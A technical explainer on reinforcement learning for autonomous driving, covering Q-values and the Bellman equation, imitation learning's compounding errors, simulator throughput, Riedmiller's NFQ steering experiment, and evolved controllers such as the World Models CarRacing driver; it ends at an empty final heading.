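# Reinforcement learning for autonomous driving: steering, merging, camera-based control and the limits of data efficiency

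## What does it mean to treat driving as a reinforcement-learning problem?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program gets better at a series of decisions by trying actions and receiving a numerical score, the reward. The program starts with no information about which actions work, so many of its early ones are bad, but it shifts towards those that earn more reward. The method is best known from games such as Go and StarCraft, but researchers have applied it to cars since at least 2007, when a real car learned to steer by trial and error.

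Most self-driving systems don't rely on reinforcement learning. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) describes the conventional design as a pipeline of separate modules that detect surrounding objects, locate the car, plan a path, and operate the steering and pedals. Engineers write much of the decision-making as rules. The main learned alternative is imitation learning, which trains a program to reproduce recorded human driving. Reinforcement learning needs neither a rule for every situation nor a library of recordings, but it requires far more practice than any human driver gets.

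### The driving loop

One narrow driving task is keeping a car in its lane on an empty road at 36 km/h. The controller makes ten decisions a second, so the car travels one metre between them.

The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including the car's distance from the lane centre, its angle to the lane, its speed, the bend ahead and the grip of the tyres. The *observation* is the part of the state that the driving program receives. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced an open-source simulator of the same name, in which an observation can include camera images and readings such as speed and GPS position. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies on a simulated map of the Estonian city of Tartu and gave them the distance from the lane centre and the heading angle directly.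 They varied the tyre friction from car to car but hid it from the policies, which had to drive without knowing how slippery the road was.

The *action* is what the program can do in response. In CARLA that means steering, throttle and brake. In the lane example, it is enough to let the program steer a little left, go straight or steer a little right. The set of available actions can affect how well a car drives. Sisask and colleagues first gave their simulated cars only sharp steering angles, and the cars struggled to stay aligned with the road until the team added gentler ones.

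A *policy* is the function that maps what the car observes to an action. It is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are tuned during training. After each action, the environment returns a *reward*. In the lane example, the reward is 1 minus the distance from the lane centre in metres, and leaving the lane subtracts 10 points and ends the drive. One step of experience (state, action, reward, next state) is called a *transition*, so the lane-keeping car produces ten transitions a second.

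Real studies add up many reward terms. Sisask and colleagues reward a car for reaching waypoints, staying near the lane centre and pointing along the lane, and penalise it for collisions, red-light violations and harsh acceleration. The relative sizes of these terms matter. At the strongest settings they used, the car loses 2 points for a collision at 36 km/h and about 0.001 points per decision for driving half a metre off centre, so one crash counts as much as three minutes of driving that far off centre.

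### Return, Q-value and the Bellman equation

A driver that chased only the next reward would drive badly. Pointing the nose hard at the lane centre earns the most right now and overshoots a second later. Reinforcement learning therefore maximises the *return*, the sum of future rewards with later rewards discounted:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for the decision at step $t$, and the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the driver gives to later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten decisions (one second) away has a weight of about 0.35. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the weight takes a hundred decisions (ten seconds) to fall to about 0.37. The same $\gamma$ covers a longer time if decisions are less frequent. *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving*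 (Xie and Liu, 2026) uses 0.99 with a decision every quarter of a second, so the weight falls to about 0.37 after 25 seconds.

The *Q-value* attaches a return to a choice. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook, define it as the expected return from taking an action in a state and following the policy thereafter:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ \text{then follow } \pi\,\right]$$

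The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over whatever chance is involved, and $\pi$ is the policy. If a driver knew the Q-values of the best possible policy, written $Q^*$, it could drive perfectly by picking the action with the highest one each time. It doesn't know them, and it cannot wait for the end of every possible drive to find out. The *Bellman equation* gets round this by tying each Q-value to the ones that follow it:

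$$Q^{*}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^{*}(s',a')\,\right]$$

The value of an action now is the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best action $a'$ in the next state $s'$.

The arithmetic is short enough to do by hand. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9. The car sits 0.5 m right of centre, already angled a little to the left, and the policy picks "a little left". A tenth of a second later the car is 0.4 m from centre, so the reward is 0.6. Suppose the current estimates for this new state are 7.0 for left, 6.5 for straight and 5.0 for right. The best of them is 7.0, and the Bellman equation gives a target of

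$$0.6 + 0.9 \times 7.0 = 6.9.$$

If the old estimate for the action just taken was 6.0, it was 0.9 too low. A single transition may be unrepresentative, so the learner corrects only part of the error. With a learning rate of 0.1, it corrects a tenth of the error, raising the estimate to 6.09.

Penalties affect the values of earlier actions in the same way. Suppose the car is 0.8 m off centre and will cross the line whatever it does. Every action there ends the drive with a reward of −10, so the estimates settle at −10. The action that brought the car there earned a reward of 0.2, so its target is $0.2 + 0.9 \times (-10) = -8.8$. An action that would have turned the car back keeps its higher value. Over many updates, the low values spread to earlier decisions until they reach one where steering still helps.

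A table could hold all the estimates if the road had only a few dozen states. Distance, angle and speed vary continuously, so in practice a neural network makes the estimates. Correcting the estimate for one situation also shifts the estimates for similar ones, which greatly reduces the experience needed. But Xie and Liu point out that the training target includes the network's own prediction for the next state, so an error in that prediction feeds into the next round of training and can build up.

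### Ways of learning from experience

A learner that always takes the action it currently rates highest never finds out whether it has underrated another, so it has to *explore*. One common method picks a random action with some small probability and the highest-rated action otherwise. At a probability of 5%, the lane-keeping car would jerk the wheel at random about once every two seconds, which is most of the reason this kind of learning is awkward on a real road.

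Algorithms also differ in which experience they can use. *On-policy* methods learn only from experience the current policy has just gathered, then discard it. *Off-policy* methods can also learn from older or other experience, which they usually store in a replay buffer and sample repeatedly. Off-policy methods learn more from each transition, but on-policy methods avoid the problems of learning from data gathered by an outdated policy. PPO, the algorithm used in the largest driving experiments so far, is on-policy.

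Methods also differ in what the network represents. *Value-based* methods, such as DQN, learn Q-values and choose the action with the highest one. This is easy with three steering choices but awkward when the steering angle can take any value, because the learner would have to search a continuous range at every step. *Policy-based* methods represent the policy directly and adjust it to increase the return. *Actor-critic* methods, such as DDPG, train a policy and a value function together. The actor chooses an action, and the critic estimates the value of that action.

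Then there is the question of whether the learner can look ahead without acting. A *model* predicts the next state and reward for any action in any state. *Model-based* methods consult one, written by hand or learned from data, while *model-free* methods have to carry out the action and observe what follows. (Training in a simulator does not make a method model-based. Most simulator-trained drivers treat the simulator as a road: they act in it and take what comes.)

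Xie and Liu compared model-based and model-free methods at a simulated crossing without traffic lights, where a car picks one of nine accelerations while four others drive through at constant speed. The car collided once in 20,000 test runs when trained with a model-based method that simulated all nine options to the end of the crossing before each training update. It collided 79 times with DQN and 26 times with a variant of DDPG. The model-based method had a large advantage because its model was exact, whereas real drivers vary their speed and nobody has an exact model of them. It also needed about 38 billion model look-ups, while the two model-free methods each used 160 million training examples.

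### Why not copy a human driver?

Imitation learning looks like the easier road. Record a good driver, collect $N$ pairs of a situation $s_i$ and the action $a_i$ that the driver took, and train the policy to make the average mismatch small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi(s_i),\, a_i\big)$$

where $\ell$ measures how far the policy's action is from the human's. The approach is old, and for simple driving it works. Tampuu and colleagues trace it to ALVINN, a small network by Dean Pomerleau that steered a test vehicle along public roads from camera and radar images. It can be cheap too. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained an imitation policy in CARLA on about 14 hours of human driving and a reinforcement-learning policy on about 12 days of simulated driving, and the second came out far behind, as *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit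 Affordances* (2019) recalls.

A good driver stays near the lane centre, so a policy trained to copy recordings of that driver sees almost no examples of getting back there. Suppose the policy leaves the car pointing a little over one degree to the right. That error is small compared with a human's normal wobble and barely affects the training loss, but it moves the car two centimetres sideways per decision. A car 1.8 m wide, centred in a 3.5 m lane, has 85 cm to spare on each side, so it crosses the line in just over four seconds. As it drifts, its observations look less and less like the recordings, and the policy's actions get worse as the need for good ones grows. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) uses the usual terms, *covariate shift* for the mismatch between the expert's states and the learner's, and *compounding errors* for what follows from it.

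The harm done by a copy's mistakes depends on whether it can recover from them. If the copy errs once in a thousand decisions and makes 600 decisions a minute, a one-minute drive contains 0.6 bad decisions on average, provided it recovers at once each time. If it never recovers, so that every decision after its first mistake is also bad, the average is about 150. Over two minutes, the average is 1.2 with immediate recovery and about 500 without any.

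When a policy learns to drive by imitation, the gap between its training error and its driving error grows at most with the square of the drive's length if the actions are discrete, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025). Changing the loss function may remove the dependence on length. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that with continuous actions, such as steering, errors can grow exponentially with length, even in a system that is stable if left alone. A low imitation error is therefore "necessary but not sufficient" evidence that a policy can drive, as *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) puts it. The decisive test is *closed-loop*, where the car's actions change what it sees next.

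Engineers can teach the car to recover from mistakes by shifting the recorded camera images sideways and pairing them with the steering that would bring the car back, or by adding noise to the human's steering during recording so that the human has to correct it. Tampuu and colleagues note that shifted images have been enough for lane-keeping. The most principled method is DAgger, in which the learner drives, an expert labels the states it reaches with the right action, and training continues on those labels. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced it with a guarantee that mistakes grow only in proportion to the drive's length. However, DAgger needs an expert to label every odd situation that a half-trained driver gets into.

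Researchers disagree about whether more recordings would solve the problem. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, argue that the weakness is built into copying and that more data alone will not remove it. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* presents early evidence that expert data with good coverage keeps errors from compounding. Both positions imply that another million hours of people driving neatly down the middle of the lane would help little, and that the recordings lack examples of trouble.

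In reinforcement learning, the policy's own driving produces examples of mistakes. When the car drifts, the policy receives the reward for drifting. Nobody has to know the correct steering angle at 60 cm off centre, because turning back earns more reward than carrying on. But the reward only evaluates what the car did, so the learner has to find better actions by repeatedly trying alternatives, including some that end in the ditch. Training therefore requires a setting where the car can crash.

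### Where a driver can practise

Public roads are a poor place to train a driving policy with reinforcement learning. One car gathers experience only in real time. Dosovitskiy and colleagues add that equipping and running even one robotic car takes substantial money and staff, and that some situations, such as a child running into the road, are too dangerous to stage. The 2019 paper on implicit affordances identified only two studies that had trained with reinforcement learning on a real car, and both handled only steering.

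Image-rendering simulators such as CARLA draw the street as a camera would see it, which makes them suitable for policies that must drive from cameras, but slow. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) reports that they run at tens of frames a second. An *object-level simulator* represents traffic as positions, sizes, speeds and lane lines, without drawing the scene. The TerraZero simulator, which Wu and colleagues built at the company Applied Intuition, runs 1.3 million steps a second on a single server-grade graphics processor (GPU). Its policies don't learn to interpret camera images, so on a real car another system has to supply the positions.

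Between the two, some recent simulators render crude images very fast. Gigapixel, by Rowe and colleagues, draws vehicles as plain boxes and lanes as flat strips and reaches 50,000 steps a second. The speeds are so far apart that they decide what anyone can attempt:

| Practice ground | Transitions per second | Time to collect one billion |
|---|---|---|
| One real car, ten decisions a second | 10 | 3.2 years |
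| Photorealistic simulator, one copy | tens (here 50) | about 8 months |
| Simplified images (Rowe and colleagues) | 50,000 | 5.6 hours |
| Object-level (Wu and colleagues) | 1.3 million | 13 minutes |

Published simulator speeds need some caution. The comparison by Wu and colleagues lists GIGAFLOW, an object-level simulator from Apple, at 530,000 steps a second on eight GPUs. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), which introduced GIGAFLOW, reports 4.4 billion transitions an hour on an eight-GPU machine, or about 1.2 million a second.

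### Counting experience

*Sample efficiency* is how few transitions a method needs to reach a given performance, and *compute efficiency* is how little computing it needs. Methods can match on one and differ widely on the other. *Pictura* (2026) trained the same camera-based driver twice, for two billion steps each, with two different programs drawing the images. The two runs produced equally good driving, so their sample efficiency was identical, but one took 3.0 hours and the other 10.2. Sisask and colleagues trained two network designs on the same GPU for 8 to 10 days each. The simpler design got through 630 years of driving and the Transformer, which was slower, through 57. On one set of CARLA test routes their driving scores were nearly the same, 30 and 29 out of 100, so the Transformer was far more sample-efficient but no more compute-efficient. When simulation needs little computing,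 researchers are tempted to use more transitions to reduce total computing, and Wu and colleagues do so deliberately.

Turning transitions into driving time takes one multiplication:

$$\text{hours} = \frac{\text{transitions} \times \text{seconds per step}}{3600}, \qquad \text{kilometres} = \text{hours} \times \text{average speed in km/h}$$

For the lane-keeping car, a million transitions at 0.1 seconds each make about 28 hours, and at 36 km/h that is 1,000 km.

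The number of seconds per step varies a good deal between studies, so transition counts alone can be very misleading. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues equate a full GIGAFLOW training run of one trillion transitions with 9,500 years of driving, or 0.3 seconds per transition. Sisask and colleagues use 0.1 seconds, so the 630 years of driving for their simpler network come to about 200 billion transitions. GIGAFLOW therefore had five times as much practice measured in transitions, but fifteen times as much measured in driving time.

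| Training run | Transitions | Seconds per step | Driving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosovitskiy and colleagues, reinforcement learning in CARLA | 10 million | 0.1 | 12 days |
| Sisask and colleagues, Transformer | about 18 billion | 0.1 | 57 years |
| Sisask and colleagues, simpler network | about 200 billion | 0.1 | 630 years |
| Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, GIGAFLOW | 1 trillion | 0.3 | 9,500 years |

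*Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* (2025) describes an extreme case, a simulator for teaching cars to drift that runs a million cars in parallel. Each car advances 30 steps a second, and each step covers 0.01 seconds of simulated time, so the simulator produces 30 million transitions a second, about 25 times GIGAFLOW's rate. But it runs 300,000 times faster than real time, compared with 360,000 times for GIGAFLOW.

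Kilometres can also be a misleading measure of experience, because the distance per transition changes as a policy learns. GIGAFLOW's first ten billion transitions covered 3 million km, or 30 cm each, while the average over the full trillion was 1.6 m. Policies early in training presumably spend much of their time crashing or barely moving.

Finally, experience counts can be confusing because learners reuse experiences. Xie and Liu count an experience each time the learner trains on it, which gives 160 million for DQN. But their DQN car took only one new action per training update, so its 2.5 million updates involved about 174 hours of driving at a quarter of a second per action.

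## How did a real car learn to steer in twenty minutes?

In 2006, during a research stay at Sebastian Thrun's lab at Stanford University, the German computer scientist Martin Riedmiller and two colleagues taught a full-size car to steer by trial and error. *Learning to drive a real car in 20 minutes* (Riedmiller, Montemerlo and Dahlkamp, 2007) reports that the car needed less than 20 minutes of driving to learn. They used no simulator and no model of how the car responds to its steering wheel.

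### What the car observed and did

The car had to follow a known path smoothly. Riedmiller, in *Neural Reinforcment Learning for Control*, a set of lecture slides, lists the six numbers that made up the state:

- the car's sideways distance from the path
- the rate at which that distance was changing
- the speed of the rear wheels
- the heading error, which is the angle between the car and the path
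- the difference between how fast the car was turning and how fast the path was
- the current angle of the steering wheel.

In *Maschinelles Lernen zur Optimierung einer autonomen Fahrspurführung*, a Hamburg master's thesis that summarises the experiment, Nikolov (2011) traces the first five inputs to earlier Stanford work on steering control. Riedmiller's slides describe the learner as having no prior knowledge. That is true of the steering rule, which it had to learn, but engineers who already knew how to steer a car had chosen the inputs.

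The learner had five actions, each of which changed the angle of the steering wheel by some amount. Because these changes add up, the learner could reach many different angles. If each action had set the wheel to a particular angle, only five positions would have been possible, and the car would have jerked between them. For relative changes to work, the steering angle has to be part of the state, since the same change has a different effect on a wheel that is already turned.

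Riedmiller scored the driving with costs instead of rewards, so a low Q-value is good and the controller picks the action with the lowest one. Writing $e$ for the distance from the path, the cost of each decision was

$$c = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |e| < 0.05 \text{ m and the wheel stays still} \\ 0.01 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Straying more than 0.5 m from the path counted as a failure, with a Q-value of 1. Even a car exactly on the path received a penalty of 0.01 whenever it moved the wheel. This makes the ride more comfortable by discouraging constant small corrections, even those that keep the car centred.

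The learning program ran on the car while it drove. Four people rode in the car during training, and a separate fall-back controller was available in the learning phases. According to Nikolov, the controller was ready after 16 minutes at up to 9 m/s (32 km/h), and then kept the car within half a metre of the path for a full lap of the test track. Riedmiller calls the steering "failure free and reasonably smooth".

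In sixteen minutes at no more than 9 m/s, the car could cover at most 8.6 km, and at ten decisions a second it would collect 9,600 transitions. The reinforcement-learning policy that Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained in the CARLA simulator had about a thousand times as much driving time, though it had to handle a whole simulated town. A lap of one track shows that the real car learned to follow that track at those speeds, but it is little evidence of how the car would handle sharper bends or faster driving.

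### How Neural Fitted Q Iteration works

The car learned with an algorithm called NFQ, which *Neural Fitted Q Iteration* (Riedmiller, 2005) introduced to fix a weakness in earlier methods that combined Q-learning with neural networks. Those methods adjusted the network after every transition and then discarded it. Every weight in a network affects its estimates for many situations, so a correction for a car drifting right on a bend can spoil the estimates for a car on a straight. The learner then has to revisit the straight to relearn them. Riedmiller found that learning this way typically took tens of thousands of attempts.

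NFQ keeps every transition and trains on all of them together:

1. Drive, and store each transition as a state, an action and the next state.
2. Compute a target Q-value for every stored transition, using the current network.
3. Refit the network until its estimates match all the targets as closely as possible.
4. Go back to step 2 with the refitted network, and add new driving to the store from time to time.

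For a stored transition from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$, the target is

$$\text{target} = c(s,a) + \gamma \min_{a'} Q_k(s',a')$$

where $Q_k$ is the network after $k$ rounds. It is the Bellman equation with costs in place of rewards, so the maximum becomes a minimum.

Suppose the car is 0.30 m to the right of the path and turns the wheel slightly left. At the next decision it is 0.29 m away, so the cost is 0.01. The current network puts the five possible next actions at 0.14, 0.09, 0.12, 0.20 and 0.31. Leaving out discounting to keep the sum simple ($\gamma = 1$), the target is

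$$0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10.$$

Since each decision away from the path adds a penalty of 0.01, a target of 0.10 is a forecast of ten more such decisions before the car settles. If the old estimate was 0.16, it was too high by six decisions. Refitting moves it towards 0.10 while also fitting the network to the targets for the other 9,599 transitions. In the next round, the refitted network might estimate 0.07 for the best next action, which would lower the target for the same transition to 0.08 without any new driving.

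Storing the data reduces the driving needed, partly because penalties spread backward faster. Suppose a wrong turn of the wheel makes it unavoidable that the car will cross the half-metre limit 15 decisions later. A learner that updates a table once per transition, in the order of driving, assigns the penalty only to the last decision of that drive. It would have to repeat the same mistake at least 15 times before the penalty reached the wrong turn. NFQ recomputes the targets for the whole drive in every round, so 15 rounds on one recording can carry the penalty back to the wrong turn.

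NFQ is also off-policy, because a transition records how the car responds to an action, however that action was chosen. Riedmiller leaves the cost out of the stored data and computes it afterwards, so an engineer who wanted the car within 3 cm of the path instead of 5 cm could change the cost formula and retrain on the old drives.

Riedmiller first tested NFQ on three simulated control problems, and converted the experience into the time it would have taken on a real machine:

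| Simulated task | Transitions | Real-time equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a pole upright (all 50 repeats succeeded) | about 1,200 | 2 minutes |
| Drive an underpowered car up a hill (average to first success) | 2,777 | 2 min 19 s |
| Balance a pole on a cart and hold the cart at a target (average to first success) | 14,440 | 4 min 49 s |

On the hill task, the best policies reached the top in an average of 28.7 steps after about 300 practice attempts. Q-learning with a table of 125,000 entries got to 29.0 steps after 300,000 attempts. Riedmiller warns that he did not mean this as a true comparison, but details of the set-up are unlikely to explain a thousandfold difference in attempts. On the cart task, the learned policies also spent a third as long away from the target as a linear controller that Riedmiller had designed by hand.

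NFQ needs less driving but more computing. Riedmiller's group used it to teach football robots to dribble, and Riedmiller reports two data-collection sessions of about 15 minutes each and two training sessions of about three hours each. This is worthwhile when the data come from a physical robot that people have to supervise. But each round of training uses every stored transition, so the computing grows with the store. Refitting a network repeatedly is easy with ten thousand transitions but would be hopeless with a billion. Later deep Q-networks train on small random samples from the store instead. *NFQ2.0* (2025), which revisits the algorithm, attributes NFQ's stability to training on all the stored data each round, and adds that NFQ introduced many new settings for engineers to tune.

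Steering is prone to a known problem in which the Q-values drift upwards. Reaching a hilltop ends the task, and the cost from then on is exactly zero. Following a path has no such end point to fix the estimates, and Riedmiller shows all the Q-values creeping up towards 1, where good and bad actions look alike. To prevent this, Riedmiller suggests either adding made-up training examples at the centre of the goal region with a target of zero, or subtracting the smallest target in the data from all the targets. If the smallest is 0.07, a target of 0.10 becomes 0.03, which preserves the differences between actions.

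### From six numbers to camera images

The Stanford car received its state as six measurements. Riedmiller's group then tried to learn from pictures, using a slot car, a toy racer that runs in a groove. The groove steers the car, so the learner controls only the speed and must go as fast as it can without flying off in the bends. *The Neuro Slot Car Racer* (Kietzmann and Riedmiller, 2009) used NFQ on a real track and added a way of selecting training data that reduced the number of samples needed. In this early work the learner still received the car's position directly rather than from images.

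A camera image is a much bigger input. Even a crude grey picture of 50 by 50 pixels contains 2,500 numbers, and NFQ would have to work out which of them matter from a cost signal of one number per decision. Lange and Riedmiller (2010), in *Deep Learning of Visual Control Policies*, split the problem in two. Their method, Deep Fitted Q, begins with an *autoencoder*, a network trained to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. With $E$ for the half that compresses an image $x$ and $D$ for the half that rebuilds it, training minimises

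$$\sum_i \lVert x_i - D(E(x_i)) \rVert^2 .$$

The images need no labels because the autoencoder learns to reproduce each image from a short code $E(x)$. After training, fitted Q-learning uses this code as the state, just as it would use measured positions and speeds. Storing the original images also lets the learner recompute the codes for all past driving and refit the Q-values whenever the autoencoder improves.

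Lange and Riedmiller learned policies from synthetic and real images without hand-written image processing. Deep Fitted Q, one of the first deep reinforcement-learning systems to learn on a physical machine, also learned to drive a slot car from raw camera pixels.

The slot car suits an autoencoder unusually well. If the camera stays still, almost the only thing that changes between pictures is the car's position, so a code that lets the network redraw the picture has to contain it. The code doesn't contain the car's speed, which takes at least two pictures to work out. On a road, the trees, shadows and sky change all the time and fill most of the frame, and training an autoencoder to redraw everything doesn't favor encoding a distant brake light over a cloud.

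### What made steering easy

A cost function that depends on whether the car is within 5 cm of the path requires a predefined path and a system that can locate the car about that precisely, so perception was already solved before learning began. In 2018, the company Wayve trained a car to follow a lane from camera images, without that help.

Mistakes also had quick consequences. At 9 m/s, a car on the path but pointing two degrees off it reaches the half-metre limit in 1.6 seconds, so the learner only has to connect an action with something that happens a moment later. It gets a cost at every decision, although the cost is the same at 10 cm from the path as at 40. Riedmiller recommends this kind of cost, and advises against using the distance to the goal unless the engineer wants to minimise total distance.

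Steering systems respond with a delay, and Nikolov found in simulation that this limits how fast a car can follow a path. If the delay is 0.3 seconds and the car makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, three earlier commands have yet to take effect when it chooses the next one. Unless the learner knows those commands, situations that look identical to it can turn out differently. Nikolov's steering controller for a model car therefore adds the last three commands to the state. It also considers only 11 steering values around the one that a conventional path-following rule gives, which keeps the car in its lane during training. Nikolov's *Maschinelles Lernen zur Steuerungsoptimierung eines autonomen Fahrzeugs* also describes an earlier project in which a one-tenth-scale car learned to steer with NFQ in three minutes.

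The Stanford car's problem was also small, with no traffic. Dividing each of its six state variables into ten levels gives a million states, or five million combinations of state and action. At ten decisions a second, a car would need about six days to try each combination once. The real car needed only 16 minutes because it stayed close to the path and because the network applied what it learned in one situation to similar ones. Adding one other vehicle, described by its position, speed and heading, would add four variables and raise the total to 50 billion combinations, or about 160 years of driving.

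## Can a driving network be evolved instead of trained by gradients?

Evolution can produce a network that drives, even from camera images. It works best when it searches over at most a few thousand numbers, and much of the work on evolved driving networks has gone into keeping that count small.

NFQ, which steered the Stanford car, adjusts its network with a *gradient*, a list that gives, for each weight, how much the training error would change if the weight rose slightly. An algorithm called *backpropagation* computes the list, and the learner moves every weight a little in the direction that shrinks the error. *Neuroevolution* needs no gradient. It treats the weights as one long list of numbers and looks for a good list by trial and selection:

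1. Propose a set of networks, the *population*, with different weights.
2. Let each network drive, and add up the rewards of its whole drive into one score, the *fitness*.
3. Keep the networks that scored best.
4. Make a new population from them and go back to step 2. Each pass is a *generation*.

In step 4, a genetic algorithm copies the survivors, sometimes mixes two of them, and adds small random changes. An evolution strategy keeps a probability distribution over weights, moves it towards the networks that scored best, and draws the next population from it.

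Evolutionary search never estimates a Q-value, so it avoids the errors that build up when a network trains on its own predictions. It also works easily with *recurrent* networks, which have a memory because they feed some of their output back in at the next step. Evolution only has to run these networks forwards, while gradient methods need backpropagation through time, which traces each error back through all the earlier steps that influenced it.

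The drawback is that evolution uses very little of the information from each drive. Suppose a network making 50 decisions a second drives well for 19 seconds and then turns the wrong way into a bend. It has made about 950 reasonable decisions and a few bad ones, but the search receives only one low score, which doesn't show which decisions caused it, and probably discards the network. Unlike NFQ, evolution also cannot reuse the drive, because the score applies only to the network that was driving.

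### A million weights from a short list of numbers

TORCS, The Open Racing Car Simulator, was a standard test for learning programs in the 2010s. The programs usually received a small set of measurements chosen for the task. Koutnik, Cuccu and colleagues (2013), in *Evolving Large-Scale Neural Networks for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead gave their networks video images from the driver's seat. These networks needed over a million weights, and the researchers considered it infeasible to evolve even tens of thousands individually.

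They therefore evolved a compressed description of the weights, using the same kind of mathematics that compresses photographs. In a simplified one-dimensional version, a row of $n$ weights is a sum of waves:

$$w_j = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} c_k \cos\left(\frac{\pi k\,(2j+1)}{2n}\right), \qquad j = 0, \dots, n-1$$

Evolution searches only for the $K$ coefficients $c_k$, and the formula then gives all $n$ weights. Suppose two coefficients set the 50 weights that connect a row of 50 pixels to a neuron. The wave for $k=1$ falls smoothly from about +1 at the left edge to about −1 at the right. A positive $c_1$ alone therefore gives a neuron that responds when the left of the picture is brighter than the right, which might be useful for finding a bend. The wave for $k=2$ is positive at both edges and negative in the middle, so adding it makes the neuron also respond to differences in brightness between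 the edges and the centre.

The evolved recurrent networks in *Evolving Large-Scale Neural Networks for Vision-Based TORCS* (2013) drove a car around a TORCS track. Koutnik, Cuccu and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to drive in the simulator from vision. *On Learning to Think* (2015), by their co-author Jürgen Schmidhuber, adds that these were the largest recurrent controllers evolved until then, and that they learned to see and steer from scratch.

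Evolution chose only the coefficients that generated the network's million weights, so the million figure is a little misleading, and the network could only be as varied as the coefficients allowed. A short list of coefficients describes smooth patterns well, and a race track seen from the driver's seat consists mostly of large patches of road, grass and sky. A neuron that responds to a small, distant object needs weights that change sharply from one pixel to the next, which takes many more coefficients, so the same method would probably have had more trouble with pedestrians.

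### Evolving the eyes separately

In 2014, Koutnik, Schmidhuber and Gomez replaced the million-weight network on the same task with an extremely small recurrent controller. In *Evolving deep unsupervised convolutional networks for vision-based reinforcement learning*, they first shrank each image to a short list of features, then gave that list to the controller.

The compressor was a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image so that the same few weights can detect a pattern anywhere in it. The team evolved it on unlabelled images to maximise the differences between the feature lists it produced for different images. It scored badly if it gave a left-hand bend and a right-hand bend nearly the same features, because no controller could then tell them apart. A second evolutionary search found the controller's weights. In a further version that year, the two searches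 took turns, and the compressor evolved on pictures that the controllers had collected while driving.

Unlike Lange and Riedmiller's autoencoder, this compressor only had to keep pictures distinct. Neither objective measures driving, so it helps that the training pictures come from drives, where the road varies a great deal. *Autoencoder-augmented Neuroevolution for Visual Doom Playing* (2017) kept the split between a compressor and an evolved controller, but trained the compressor, the larger network, by backpropagation, which suits it much better than evolution does.

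### World Models and the 867-weight driver

The best-known evolved driver, from Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018), has the same split. It plays CarRacing, a simple game in which a car drives round a randomly generated track seen from above. The network controls steering, acceleration and braking. The game divides 1,000 points among the track's tiles, awards each tile's share when the car reaches it, and deducts 0.1 points per frame. A drive lasts at most 1,000 frames, or 20 seconds. The game counts as solved at an average of 900 points over 100 drives, so a car has to complete nearly every track within the time limit.

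Ha and Schmidhuber built the driver from three networks:

- The *vision* network is an autoencoder with 4.3 million weights. It compresses an image of 64 by 64 colour pixels, or 12,288 numbers, to a code of 32. It is a variational autoencoder, which encodes each picture as a small cloud of possible codes instead of a single point.
- The *memory* network is recurrent and has 422,368 weights. It predicts the next code from the current code, the action and its own memory, which consists of 256 numbers. Its output is a range of possible next codes with probabilities, because the future is uncertain.
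- The *controller* multiplies the 32 code numbers and the 256 memory numbers by weights and adds them up, once for each of the three controls. With one constant per control, that makes $(32+256) \times 3 + 3 = 867$ weights.

The first two networks were trained by backpropagation on 10,000 recorded drives in which the car acted at random, and each took less than an hour on a single GPU. Only the controller used the reward, and it was small enough to train by evolution.

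Ha and Schmidhuber evolved it with CMA-ES (Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy), which they chose because it works well for up to a few thousand numbers. It draws each candidate list of weights $\theta_i$ from a bell-shaped distribution, then moves the centre $m$ of that distribution to a weighted average of the best candidates:

$$\theta_i = m + \sigma\, y_i, \quad y_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, C), \qquad m \leftarrow \sum_{i=1}^{\mu} w_i\, \theta_{(i)}$$

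Here $\theta_{(i)}$ is the candidate with the $i$-th best score, and $\mu$ is the number of top candidates used. The shares $w_i$ add up to 1, and better candidates get larger shares. The step size $\sigma$ sets how widely the search spreads, and the matrix $C$ records which weights should change together. If the best candidates all turned harder and braked earlier, the next generation will contain more candidates that do both.

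| Driver | Average score over 100 drives | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 343 | ±18 |
| A3C, an actor-critic method (two versions) | 591 and 652 | ±45 and ±10 |
| Best entry on the public leaderboard | 838 | ±11 |
| Evolved controller with the image code only (99 weights) | 632 | ±251 |
| The same with an extra layer (1,443 weights) | 788 | ±141 |
| Evolved controller with image code and memory (867 weights) | 906 | ±21 |

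Ha and Schmidhuber knew of no earlier driver that had solved the game. In the last two rows, the controller with the extra layer had more weights than the winner but scored 118 points less, so the winner's advantage came from its memory. Without memory, the controller could not judge the car's speed, and the car wobbled and ran wide on sharp corners.

The best controller only narrowly beat the pass mark, averaging 900.46 in a longer test of 1,024 drives. As one would expect from an autoencoder, the vision network also failed to reproduce some of the road tiles that mattered for the score.

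### How much driving the search consumed

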